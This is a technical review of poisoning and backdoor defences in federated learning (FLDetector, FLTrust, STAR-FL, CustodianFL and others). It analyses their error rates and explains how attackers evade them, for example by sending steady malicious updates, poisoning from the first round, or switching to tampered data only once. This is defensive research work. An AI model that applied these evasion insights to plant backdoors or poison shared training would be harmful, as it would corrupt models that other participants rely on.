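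| Dataset | FedBuff, no attackers | FLDetector, no attackers | AsyncFilter, no attackers | Attacks under which FLDetector did worse than FedBuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.0% | 95.1% | 97.2% | 4 of 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.5% | 82.5% | 85.3% | 3 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 2 of 4 |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 56.0% | 53.4% | 53.4% | 2 of 4 |

With no attackers, FLDetector lowered the model's accuracy by 2 to 4 points, most likely because it excluded honest clients. Under attack, it did worse than FedBuff, which does no filtering, in 11 of 16 cases. It helped a great deal in some of the other cases, such as one attack on CINIC-10 where accuracy was 46% with FLDetector and 10% with FedBuff. AsyncFilter matched or beat FLDetector in all 16 cases and did worse than FedBuff in four.

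It is unclear how much of FLDetector's accuracy loss was due to late updates, because the paper reports no false positive rates and has no matching run in which the server waited for every client. The clients also took many local steps on very uneven data, and on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 they used Adam, so FLDetector might have lost accuracy even without delays. In Fashion-MNIST runs with more uneven client speeds, FLDetector fell below FedBuff under all four attacks, by 1.6 to 11.9 points. This suggests that delay was part of the cause, but doesn't separate its effect from those of the other factors.

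### Attackers who train as prescribed

A client that follows the training program on tampered data sends the true gradient of its loss on that data, so the relation behind FLDetector holds for it as it does for an honest client. FLDetector can detect such a client only if its loss has unusual curvature or its gradients have unusual noise.

Changing labels often affects curvature less than one might expect. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the Hessian for one example has two parts:

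$$\nabla^2 f = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J + \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla^2 z_k$$

The vector $z$ holds the network's raw score for each class, $J$ contains the derivatives of those scores with respect to the parameters, $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The label appears only in the second part. In a model whose scores are linear in its parameters, such as logistic regression, that part is zero, so a client with wrong labels has the same curvature as it would with correct ones. In a deep network, the second part matters most when the predicted probabilities are far from the labels. Wrong labels can then change the curvature, but so can correctly labelled examples that the model predicts poorly. A backdoor trigger also alters the inputs, which affects both parts.

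Noise in a client's updates can be a stronger clue. If half of a client's examples push a parameter in one direction and half push it in the other, the updates from its random batches will vary more than those of a client whose examples agree. An honest client with very mixed data will also show this extra variation.

### Why FLDetector caught backdoors

FLDetector did well against clients of this kind in tests by Zhang and colleagues, which seems to contradict the argument above. In two of the backdoor attacks, the malicious clients trained on data that included images with a trigger and a false label. Attackers often multiply the resulting updates to give them more influence, but Zhang and colleagues set the multiplier to 1, not 100, to make the attacks harder to detect, so the clients sent their updates unscaled.

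A variant that the researchers included for comparison suggests an explanation. It scores each client only by the length of its updates, without using the predictions. The table shows the share of clients each version classified correctly under one of these attacks, the scaling attack, with FLDetector's figure first.

| Aggregation rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 81% / 97% | 88% / 96% | 85% / 82% |
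| Krum | 98% / 97% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 68% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% / 92% | 100% / 96% | 98% / 92% |
| Median | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 90% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, update length alone detected malicious clients about as well as the full FLDetector method. The malicious clients must have sent longer updates than most honest ones, even without scaling them up. This makes sense if the global model had not yet learned the backdoor, because it would have misclassified every image with a trigger, and large mistakes produce large gradients. FLDetector doesn't divide a client's prediction error by the length of its update, so a client with long updates tends to have large errors too. It probably caught many of these attackers because their updates were long and noisy rather than because they were inconsistent with the clients' earlier updates. On FEMNIST, where honest writers differ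 more, the predictions clearly improved detection.

The history also helped against a third backdoor attack, in which the malicious clients altered their updates directly to keep them within a normal range. On MNIST with plain averaging, FLDetector classified every client correctly, while the length-only version misclassified every client because the malicious updates were shorter than the benign ones.

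Even good detection may not stop a backdoor. With plain averaging on MNIST, FLDetector missed 11% of the attackers in the scaling attack, about 3 of 28. After the server removed the attackers it had detected and restarted training, the attack success rate was still 99.6%. Aggregating with the median instead kept the rate at 0.5%, with or without FLDetector.

### Updates that hardly change

A client that sends nearly the same update in every round is even easier to predict. If the update is always $c$, the server predicts $c + \hat{H}^t(w_t - w_{t-1})$, so the error is only

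$$\lVert \hat{H}^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) \rVert$$

With a curvature of 2, this value is 0.4 when the model moves by 0.2 and 0.04 when it moves by 0.02. An honest client's error stays at about 0.34 because of batch noise.

The server therefore has its best chance of catching a steady attacker early in training, while the model is changing quickly. Later, FLDetector can remove honest clients instead, because it flags whichever group has the higher scores. If 72 honest clients have errors of around 0.34 and 28 steady attackers have errors of around 0.04, it will remove the honest clients. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that steady malicious updates raised test error under FLDetector to 90% or more on five datasets (on MNIST, from 4.72% to 90.02%), and that similarity-based defences mostly failed as well.

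### Early attackers, late attackers and newcomers

A detector that looks for a change in behavior finds none if a client is malicious from its first round. It builds its profile of the client from poisoned updates, so further poisoned updates will look normal. FLTracer, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, normally confirms most suspected backdoors by checking for a change in the client's own features. For attacks that begin in the first round, it drops this requirement and treats every client that differs suspiciously from the others as malicious. In a test on CIFAR-10, this kept the attack success rate to 14% and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The researchers argue that early backdoors are also harder to plant, since the model is still learning its main task. But dropping the history requirement removes a check that protected honest clients with rare data from being flagged.

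A check against history can detect a client that turns malicious later, because its updates change. In FLTracer's main backdoor tests, the attackers trained normally for 200 rounds and then began poisoning their updates. The detector, which also compares clients with each other, caught 99% of the malicious updates on average and flagged 2.3% of the honest ones. FLDetector also catches clients that keep switching between honest and poisoned updates, because each switch produces a new prediction error.

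An attacker that switches to tampered data once and then trains on it steadily is much harder for FLDetector to catch. In the one-parameter example, it produces a single error of 1.0, as the honest user with a new hobby does, and its ten-round average rises from 0.34 to the same 0.41. After ten more rounds, the average no longer includes that error. No threshold on this score can flag the attacker without also flagging the user, because their updates are identical. The server would need other evidence, such as a hospital's confirmation that it has replaced a scanner.

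New clients have no past updates to compare with. If the server accepts them without a check, an attacker that has been caught can return under a new name. If it judges them by what a typical client would send, as VERT does, it is again comparing clients with one another, and honest newcomers with rare data will look suspicious. It could also leave their updates out of the model until it has seen enough of them, but an attacker can send honest updates during the trial and poisoned ones afterwards. The tests of FLDetector, FLTracer and AsyncFilter don't report separate error rates for newcomers.

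A trial period also delays the benefit of honest newcomers' data. In Google's keyboard training, each phone contributes only a few times, so very few phones would complete a trial of ten updates.

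## Comparing and combining the two kinds of detection

In 2025, Dou and colleagues tested FLDetector and several similarity-based detectors against the same attacks. Their results give some idea of whether the two kinds of detection make different mistakes, in which case a server could gain by using both.

### The same attacks on both kinds

The tests covered five image datasets and eleven attacks. By default, every client took part in every round, and 30% of them were malicious and attacked each time. The server ignored a flagged client for that round only, so the tests measure how well FLDetector detects malicious clients, not the effect of its usual procedure of removing clients and restarting training.

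Like FLAME, which clusters models by direction, DeepSight and FreqFed compare clients with each other. DeepSight uses changes in the output layer to estimate how uniform each client's training data was, then clusters the clients. FreqFed converts each model's weights into frequency components and removes clients whose components look unusual.

Dou and colleagues appear to have swapped the names of their two error rates. In one test on STL-10, a set of photographs, they report a detection accuracy of 70% for FLDetector, with a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of 0%. A detector that flagged every honest client could be right about at most 30% of clients, so the numbers fit only if FLDetector flagged nobody. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with the two rates switched back. Each cell shows the share of honest clients flagged, then the share of attackers caught.

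| Attack | FLDetector | FLAME | DeepSight | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% / – | 43% / – | 0% / – | 19% / – |
| Trim (untargeted) | 5% / 98% | 28% / 91% | 12% / 88% | 14% / 96% |
| Scaling (backdoor) | 0% / 100% | 20% / 93% | 12% / 88% | 16% / 83% |
| Distributed backdoor | 9% / 85% | 23% / 93% | 17% / 100% | 14% / 96% |
| Half Trim, half distributed | 4% / 67% | 25% / 96% | 16% / 55% | 22% / 85% |
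| Half scaling, half distributed | 30% / 66% | 16% / 100% | 17% / 93% | 17% / 87% |
| Adaptive (untargeted) | 13% / 80% | 18% / 66% | 20% / 71% | 14% / 73% |

FLDetector was the best of the four when all the attackers used the Trim or scaling attack, but much weaker when they used a mixture of attacks. When half used the scaling attack and half planted a distributed backdoor, only about 49% of its flags were correct, compared with 89% under the Trim attack.

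The first row matters most to an operator whose clients are usually honest. Across the five datasets, FLDetector flagged 32% to 48% of clients when none were malicious, and FLAME flagged 35% to 44%, although both methods can in principle flag nobody. FLDetector probably flagged far fewer honest clients under the Trim attack because the attackers had the largest prediction errors and made up the suspicious group by themselves.

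The share of malicious clients also affects how useful the flags are. When 10% of clients were malicious and used the Trim attack, FLAME classified 62% of clients correctly, so at most 21% of the clients it flagged were malicious. FLDetector classified 96% correctly, so at least 71% of the clients it flagged were malicious.

The two methods seem to miss different attackers. Against the mixture of Trim and distributed backdoor attacks, FLAME caught 96% of attackers and FLDetector caught 67%. If the separate training runs are comparable, at least 29% of all attackers were caught by FLAME but would have been missed by FLDetector. Whether the two methods also flag different honest clients is unknown, because Dou and colleagues report only averages for each detector, not which clients it flagged.

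Results from two further attacks on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. Against LIE, which makes small changes within the normal range, FLDetector classified 73% of clients correctly, hardly better than the 70% it would get by flagging nobody. FLAME reached 87% and DeepSight 94%. When attackers trained on wrong labels, FLDetector reached 91% and FLAME 89%. As in its original backdoor tests, FLDetector may have been reacting to long or noisy updates.

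The next table shows how often each backdoor still worked in the final CIFAR-10 model. Neurotoxin is designed to persist, the irreversible backdoor is another recent attack, and a clean-label attack does not change the labels of its poisoned examples.

| Backdoor | FLDetector | FLAME | DeepSight | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 2% | 3% | 17% | 20% |
| Distributed | 16% | 6% | 15% | 5% |
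| Neurotoxin | 34% | 35% | 35% | 60% |
| Irreversible | 45% | 25% | 37% | 17% |
| Clean-label | 45% | 19% | 29% | 33% |

FLDetector caught 70% to 77% of the attackers in the last three rows, but the ones it missed still planted a working backdoor in a third to nearly half of cases. The table leaves out the two mixed attacks because the published attack success rates for them are identical for at least six detectors, which suggests a copying error. DeepSight's detection results for the Trim and scaling attacks are also identical on all five datasets.

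### Partial participation, privacy noise and uneven data

FLDetector's advantage over FLAME under the Trim attack disappeared when only some clients took part in each round. Its accuracy was 96% with every client in every round, but 75% to 77% when the server drew between 20% and 80% of them. FLAME, which needs no history, stayed between 75% and 78% throughout. The drop fits FLDetector's need for an update from the previous round, although, oddly, drawing 80% of clients lowered accuracy as much as drawing 20%. FLDetector did better under the scaling attack, with an accuracy of 79% to 99%.

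Noise added for privacy made both methods less accurate. As the noise rose to its highest level, FLDetector's accuracy under the Trim attack fell from 96% to 75%, and FLAME's fell from 78% to 61%. That much noise also reduced the accuracy of a model trained by plain averaging, with no attackers, from 85% to 70%.

The results on non-IID data are harder to interpret. Dou and colleagues divide the clients into one group per class and send each example to its class's group with probability $q$, sharing the rest equally among the other groups. With ten classes, $q = 0.1$ gives IID data, and larger values spread the classes less evenly across the groups. FLDetector's accuracy under the Trim attack rose from 89% at $q = 0.1$ to 100% at $q = 0.9$. They say that varied data makes FLDetector worse, and elsewhere they describe $q = 0.1$ as the extreme non-IID case, which contradicts their definition.

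In a separate test, each client had data from only three of the ten classes, a clearly non-IID split. Averaged over six attacks, FLDetector's accuracy was 88% in the default setting and 81% in this test, while FLAME's was 82% and 77%. Uneven data therefore seems to hurt both kinds of detection by a similar amount. FLDetector also needed an extra 16 to 38 GB of server storage for its history, while FLAME needed none.

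### Comparing clients with data on the server

A server can avoid relying entirely on clients' updates if it has some data of its own. *FLTrust* (2020) has the server collect a small clean training set, called the root dataset, and compute its own update $g_0$ from it in each round. Each client's weight depends on how well its update agrees with the server's:

$$\text{weight}_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\big)$$

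FLTrust also rescales every update to the length of $g_0$, so a client gains nothing by sending a longer one. Clients whose updates point away from the server's get no weight. The method needs neither a history of updates nor an honest majority of clients. In its designers' tests on six datasets, it protected the model against a large share of malicious clients, even ones that knew how the defence worked.

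Dou and colleagues got much worse results. On CIFAR-10, their version of FLTrust missed 41% of the attackers in the scaling attack, and the backdoor worked 45% of the time. A client that plants a backdoor usually trains on the main task as well, which keeps its update roughly aligned with the server's. If the normal and backdoor parts of an update are equally long and at right angles to each other, the update's cosine similarity with the normal direction is still 0.71.

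The main drawback is the need for a root dataset. A group of hospitals might agree on a set of shared scans, but a keyboard company can't easily collect a clean sample of private messages. If the root dataset has no examples of a rare disease, updates from an honest specialist clinic may differ from the server's and be given less weight. The clinic is then penalized because of a gap in the server's data rather than because it differs from the majority of clients.

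SafeFL, Dou and colleagues' own method, makes artificial data so that the server doesn't have to collect any:

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models, combines only the largest cluster and saves each global model.
2. It picks two saved models 15 rounds apart, trains the earlier one on 100 artificial examples, and adjusts the examples so that the result moves closer to the later model. It repeats this thousands of times.
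3. In later rounds, it measures the loss of each client's model on the artificial examples and treats unusual losses as suspicious.

The examples don't need to look like real data as long as honest and poisoned models perform differently on them. But the server makes them from models that its first clustering step has protected, so SafeFL still depends on an honest majority early on. SafeFL also needs 8 to 22 GB of extra storage, and the examples might reveal something about clients' data.

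One version, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and keeps the largest cluster. It classified at least 94% of clients correctly in every main test. But replacing the algorithm that clusters the losses cut its accuracy under the Trim attack from 100% to 70%, which is no better than flagging no clients.

The other version, SafeFL-ML, keeps only clients with losses at or below the median, so it flags half of all clients. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, it has to flag at least 20 honest ones, which limits its accuracy to 80%, but the paper reports 87% to 100% in its main tests. With no attackers, the limit is 50%, but the paper reports 92% to 99%. Either the experiments used a different rule or the figures are wrong. Together with the swapped labels and repeated rows, this discrepancy makes the benchmark too unreliable to establish small differences between detectors.

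### What two tests can gain

Suppose a history test flags 10% of honest clients and misses 20% of attackers, while a similarity test flags 5% of honest clients and misses 30% of attackers. A server can flag clients that fail either test or only those that fail both. If the tests' errors are independent, an honest client passes both with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, so the first rule flags 14.5% of honest clients. It misses the 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of attackers that pass both tests. The last column below assumes that 2% of clients are malicious.

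| Rule | Honest clients flagged | Attackers missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| History test alone | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Similarity test alone | 5% | 30% | 22% |
| Flag on either | 14.5% | 6% | 12% |
| Flag only on both | 0.5% | 44% | 70% |

Neither rule is better in general. Flagging clients that fail either test suits a server that expects many attackers and has plenty of similar honest clients, since losing a few of those would do little harm. Flagging only clients that fail both tests protects honest clients with rare data but lets almost half of the attackers through.

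The errors are unlikely to be independent, however. A client with little data sends noisy updates that fall far from both its predicted update and other clients' updates. Unusual data can also set a client apart from its peers and give it a curvature that doesn't match FLDetector's shared estimate. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two false positive rates and $r$ is the correlation between the errors, the share of honest clients that fail both tests is

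$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If the two tests' errors on honest clients have a correlation of 0.3, 2.5% of honest clients fail both tests, instead of 0.5% if the errors are independent, and the share of correct flags falls from 70% to 32%. In the worst case, every honest client that the similarity test flags also fails the history test. Flagging only clients that fail both tests then clears none of those honest clients and misses more attackers than the similarity test alone.

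The two tests can also miss the same attackers. A client that trains steadily on tampered data and sends updates close to the majority's will pass both. A second test helps most when attackers who pass one test are more likely to fail the other.

### STAR-FL

Tabassum and Wu (2026) combined the two kinds of detection in *STAR-FL* and also evaluated each separately. Their similarity test reduces each client's final-layer update to two numbers, divides the clients into two clusters and treats the cluster whose members are more alike as malicious, much as FoolsGold would. It also removes updates that lie far from the centre of their cluster. The history test scores each client's update against a running average of that client's updates, divides the scores into groups and flags the updates in the smaller group.

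A third step examines individual parameters instead of identifying clients. For each one, the server counts how many of the remaining updates are positive and how many are negative. If neither sign leads by more than three or four, the server assumes that attackers are influencing that parameter and reverses the direction of the combined change.

The history test has a flaw, because its running average includes the update it is meant to check. If $R$ is the old average, $u$ is the new update and $\beta$ is the decay parameter, the score is the cosine similarity between $\beta R + (1-\beta)u$ and $u$. For an update at right angles to an equally long past average, this is

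$$\frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{\beta^2 + (1-\beta)^2}}$$

With a decay of 0.5, the score is 0.71, even though the new update has nothing in common with the old ones. Comparing the update with $R$ alone would give 0. A decay of 0.9 lowers the score to 0.11, but a new update ten times as long would score 0.74 because it would dominate the average. A large sudden change can therefore score as more consistent than a small one.

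Tabassum and Wu also describe two different ways to combine the tests. The text of their paper describes removing clients that both tests flag, but their algorithm keeps only clients that both tests clear, so it removes any client that either test flags. In the arithmetic above, the first rule would remove 0.5% of honest clients and the second would remove 14.5%.

The experiments used 20 clients, half of which took part in each round, and the attackers inserted the trigger every third round. The table shows the results with two malicious clients (10%) and IID data. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images of the class under attack, then the attack success rate.

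| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity test | 98.3% / 2.0% | 69.2% / 4.6% |
| History test | 98.8% / 1.9% | 67.7% / 6.5% |
| Both tests | 98.2% / 2.6% | 63.8% / 4.2% |
| Sign count only | 96.8% / 1.3% | 57.4% / 4.7% |
| Both tests and sign count | 97.5% / 2.3% | 57.7% / 3.2% |

Combining the tests gave little or no benefit here. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack succeeded slightly more often with both tests than with either one. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded slightly less often, but accuracy on the attacked class fell by 4 to 5 points. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of dogs, the class under attack, so the drop in attack success from 4.6% to 4.2% is a difference of four images, while the drop in accuracy from 69.2% to 63.8% is a difference of 54 images.

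Even the remaining 4.2% may not come from the backdoor. With both tests in use, the model misclassified 36% of ordinary dog pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the other nine classes, the model would label about 4% of dogs as horses, the attackers' target class, even without a trigger.

The drop in accuracy suggests that the experiments followed the algorithm, not the text. A server that removes only clients flagged by both tests would normally remove fewer clients than one that uses either test alone, so there would be no obvious reason for accuracy to drop.

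This setting also gave the similarity test few pairs of poisoned updates to detect. If the server draws 10 of 20 clients at random, it draws both attackers in only 24% of rounds. The attackers poison a third of rounds, so two poisoned updates arrive together in about 8% of all rounds, or two or three of the 30 rounds on Fashion-MNIST. The test still treats one of its two clusters as malicious in the other rounds.

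Filtering looks more useful with 30% malicious clients. Against an earlier defence that relies on a similar sign count, the backdoor succeeded 49% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.6% and 4.1% against the full STAR-FL. Against FoolsGold, it succeeded 40% and 71% of the time. Tabassum and Wu don't test the two filters separately at this level, so either one might account for most of the improvement. On Fashion-MNIST, STAR-FL's overall accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with no attack, and on CIFAR-10 it was 6 points lower.

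The defence weakened considerably on non-IID data. In the most uneven setting, with 30% malicious clients, the attack succeeded 20% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 13% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 73% with IID data to 43%. There is no matching run without the filters, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the uneven data and how much from removing honest clients. Tabassum and Wu had already adapted the similarity test for these runs to avoid excluding honest clients. The adapted test set the number of clusters automatically and no longer removed distant updates.

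### Using history to decide when to compare clients

A server can also run the tests one after the other. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents CustodianFL, which is designed for systems where attacks are rare. It first runs a check across rounds, and the result determines whether it also runs a check across clients.

The first check computes the cosine similarity of each client's new model to the last global model and to an earlier model that the server accepted from the same client. The server removes clients only in rounds where at least one of these similarities falls below a threshold. In those rounds, it measures the distance of every client's model from the last global model, computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances, and removes every client whose distance exceeds $\mu + \lambda\sigma$.

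A single honest client can set off the alarm. If each honest client has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, false alarms will occur in 10% of clean rounds with 10 clients and in 63% with 100. The design therefore protects honest clients best in small federations, where Han and colleagues expect companies to use it.

The number of honest clients removed after a false alarm depends on $\lambda$. The paper calls its method a three-sigma rule, but most of its tests set $\lambda$ to 0.5. If honest distances follow a normal distribution, this setting removes 31% of honest clients whenever the second check runs without an attacker present. With 10 clients and false alarms in 10% of clean rounds, the average loss is about 3% of honest clients per clean round, far less than the 31% lost if the second check ran every time.

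A true three-sigma rule couldn't work with 10 clients, because a single extreme value raises the standard deviation so much that the value can never lie more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. Several attackers make this worse. If six honest clients are at a distance of 1 and four attackers are at 10, the mean is 4.6 and the standard deviation is 4.65. A cut-off $\lambda = 0.5$ standard deviations above the mean is 6.9 and catches all four attackers, while $\lambda = 3$ gives a cut-off of 18.5 and catches none.

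In a test with 4 of 10 clients malicious and a similarity threshold of 0.5, the first check correctly judged whether there was an attack in at least 93% of rounds. When the attackers sent random weights, which are easy to recognise, the second check caught all 400 malicious models over 100 rounds and removed no honest ones. For backdoors, Han and colleagues report that the model's test accuracy stayed near its level without an attack, but this is weak evidence of whether the backdoors worked.

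The staged design misses an attacker that passes either check. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so a poisoned model that turns less than that from both references doesn't trigger the alarm, and the server never compares it with other clients' models. For attackers who adapt to the defence, Han and colleagues use a version that drops the comparison with the client's past and mostly tests how far each model has moved from the shared one.

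CustodianFL also lets clients verify that the server ran the checks, using a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing about other clients' models. Producing a proof took 33 to 100 seconds, and verifying it took 3 milliseconds. To reduce computation, the server checks only the second-to-last layer, which in one network has 7,936 of the 1.2 million parameters.

### Trust scores

A system can multiply two scores and use the result as a weight instead of flagging clients. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) does this in DFL-C, a system with no central server, intended for groups of machines such as robots. The participants first agree on a common set of updates, so that an attacker can't send different versions to different participants. Each participant then computes the same weights from that set.

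The first score, $C_i$, is close to 1 if client $i$'s update lies near its closest peers, as in Krum. The second, $T_i$, is close to 1 if the client's updates have changed little from round to round:

$$T_i = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\gamma_2 W}\sum_{w=1}^{W}\lVert g_i^{t-w} - g_i^{t-w-1}\rVert^2\right), \qquad q_i = \sqrt{C_i\,T_i}$$

Here $W$ is the number of past changes considered and $\gamma_2$ sets how strict the score is about them. A client with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets $q_i = 0.3$, while one with two scores of 0.5 gets 0.5, so a very low score on one test lowers $q_i$ sharply. The system then divides $q_i$ by the sum of $q$ over all accepted clients and averages the result with the client's old trust score, giving the result 20% of the weight.

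The stability score has different faults from STAR-FL's history test. The formula only uses updates up to $g_i^{t-1}$, so a sudden change in the current round doesn't affect $T_i$ until the next one. Because the old trust score keeps 80% of its weight, trust takes four bad rounds to fall by more than half. The score also ignores movement of the global model. A client that sends the same poisoned update every time gets a perfect stability score, while an honest client loses points as its gradient changes during normal training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden but legitimate change in data can lower the score, and they recommend the method for updates that change smoothly.

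The tests used 4 to 13 participants. With ten participants and non-IID Fashion-MNIST data, attackers who trained on wrong labels lowered DFL-C's accuracy only from 69% to 68%. A rival system, BALANCE, averaged 55% under the same kind of attack, but each of its participants received updates from only five neighbours, while each DFL-C participant received updates from nearly everyone. DFL-C without trust scores is a fairer comparison. It was clearly less accurate when attackers used wrong labels and more vulnerable to a backdoor in the early rounds. The trust scores seem to help, but no test removed one score and kept the other, so the benefit could come entirely from comparing clients with their peers.

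STAR-FL's and DFL-C's tests all use image classifiers, and CustodianFL's only language task uses a small network trained on Shakespeare's plays. None of these tests covers federated fine-tuning of a large language model. Behfar and Mortier used a small language model, but their adapted version of FLANDERS doesn't combine the two kinds of detection.
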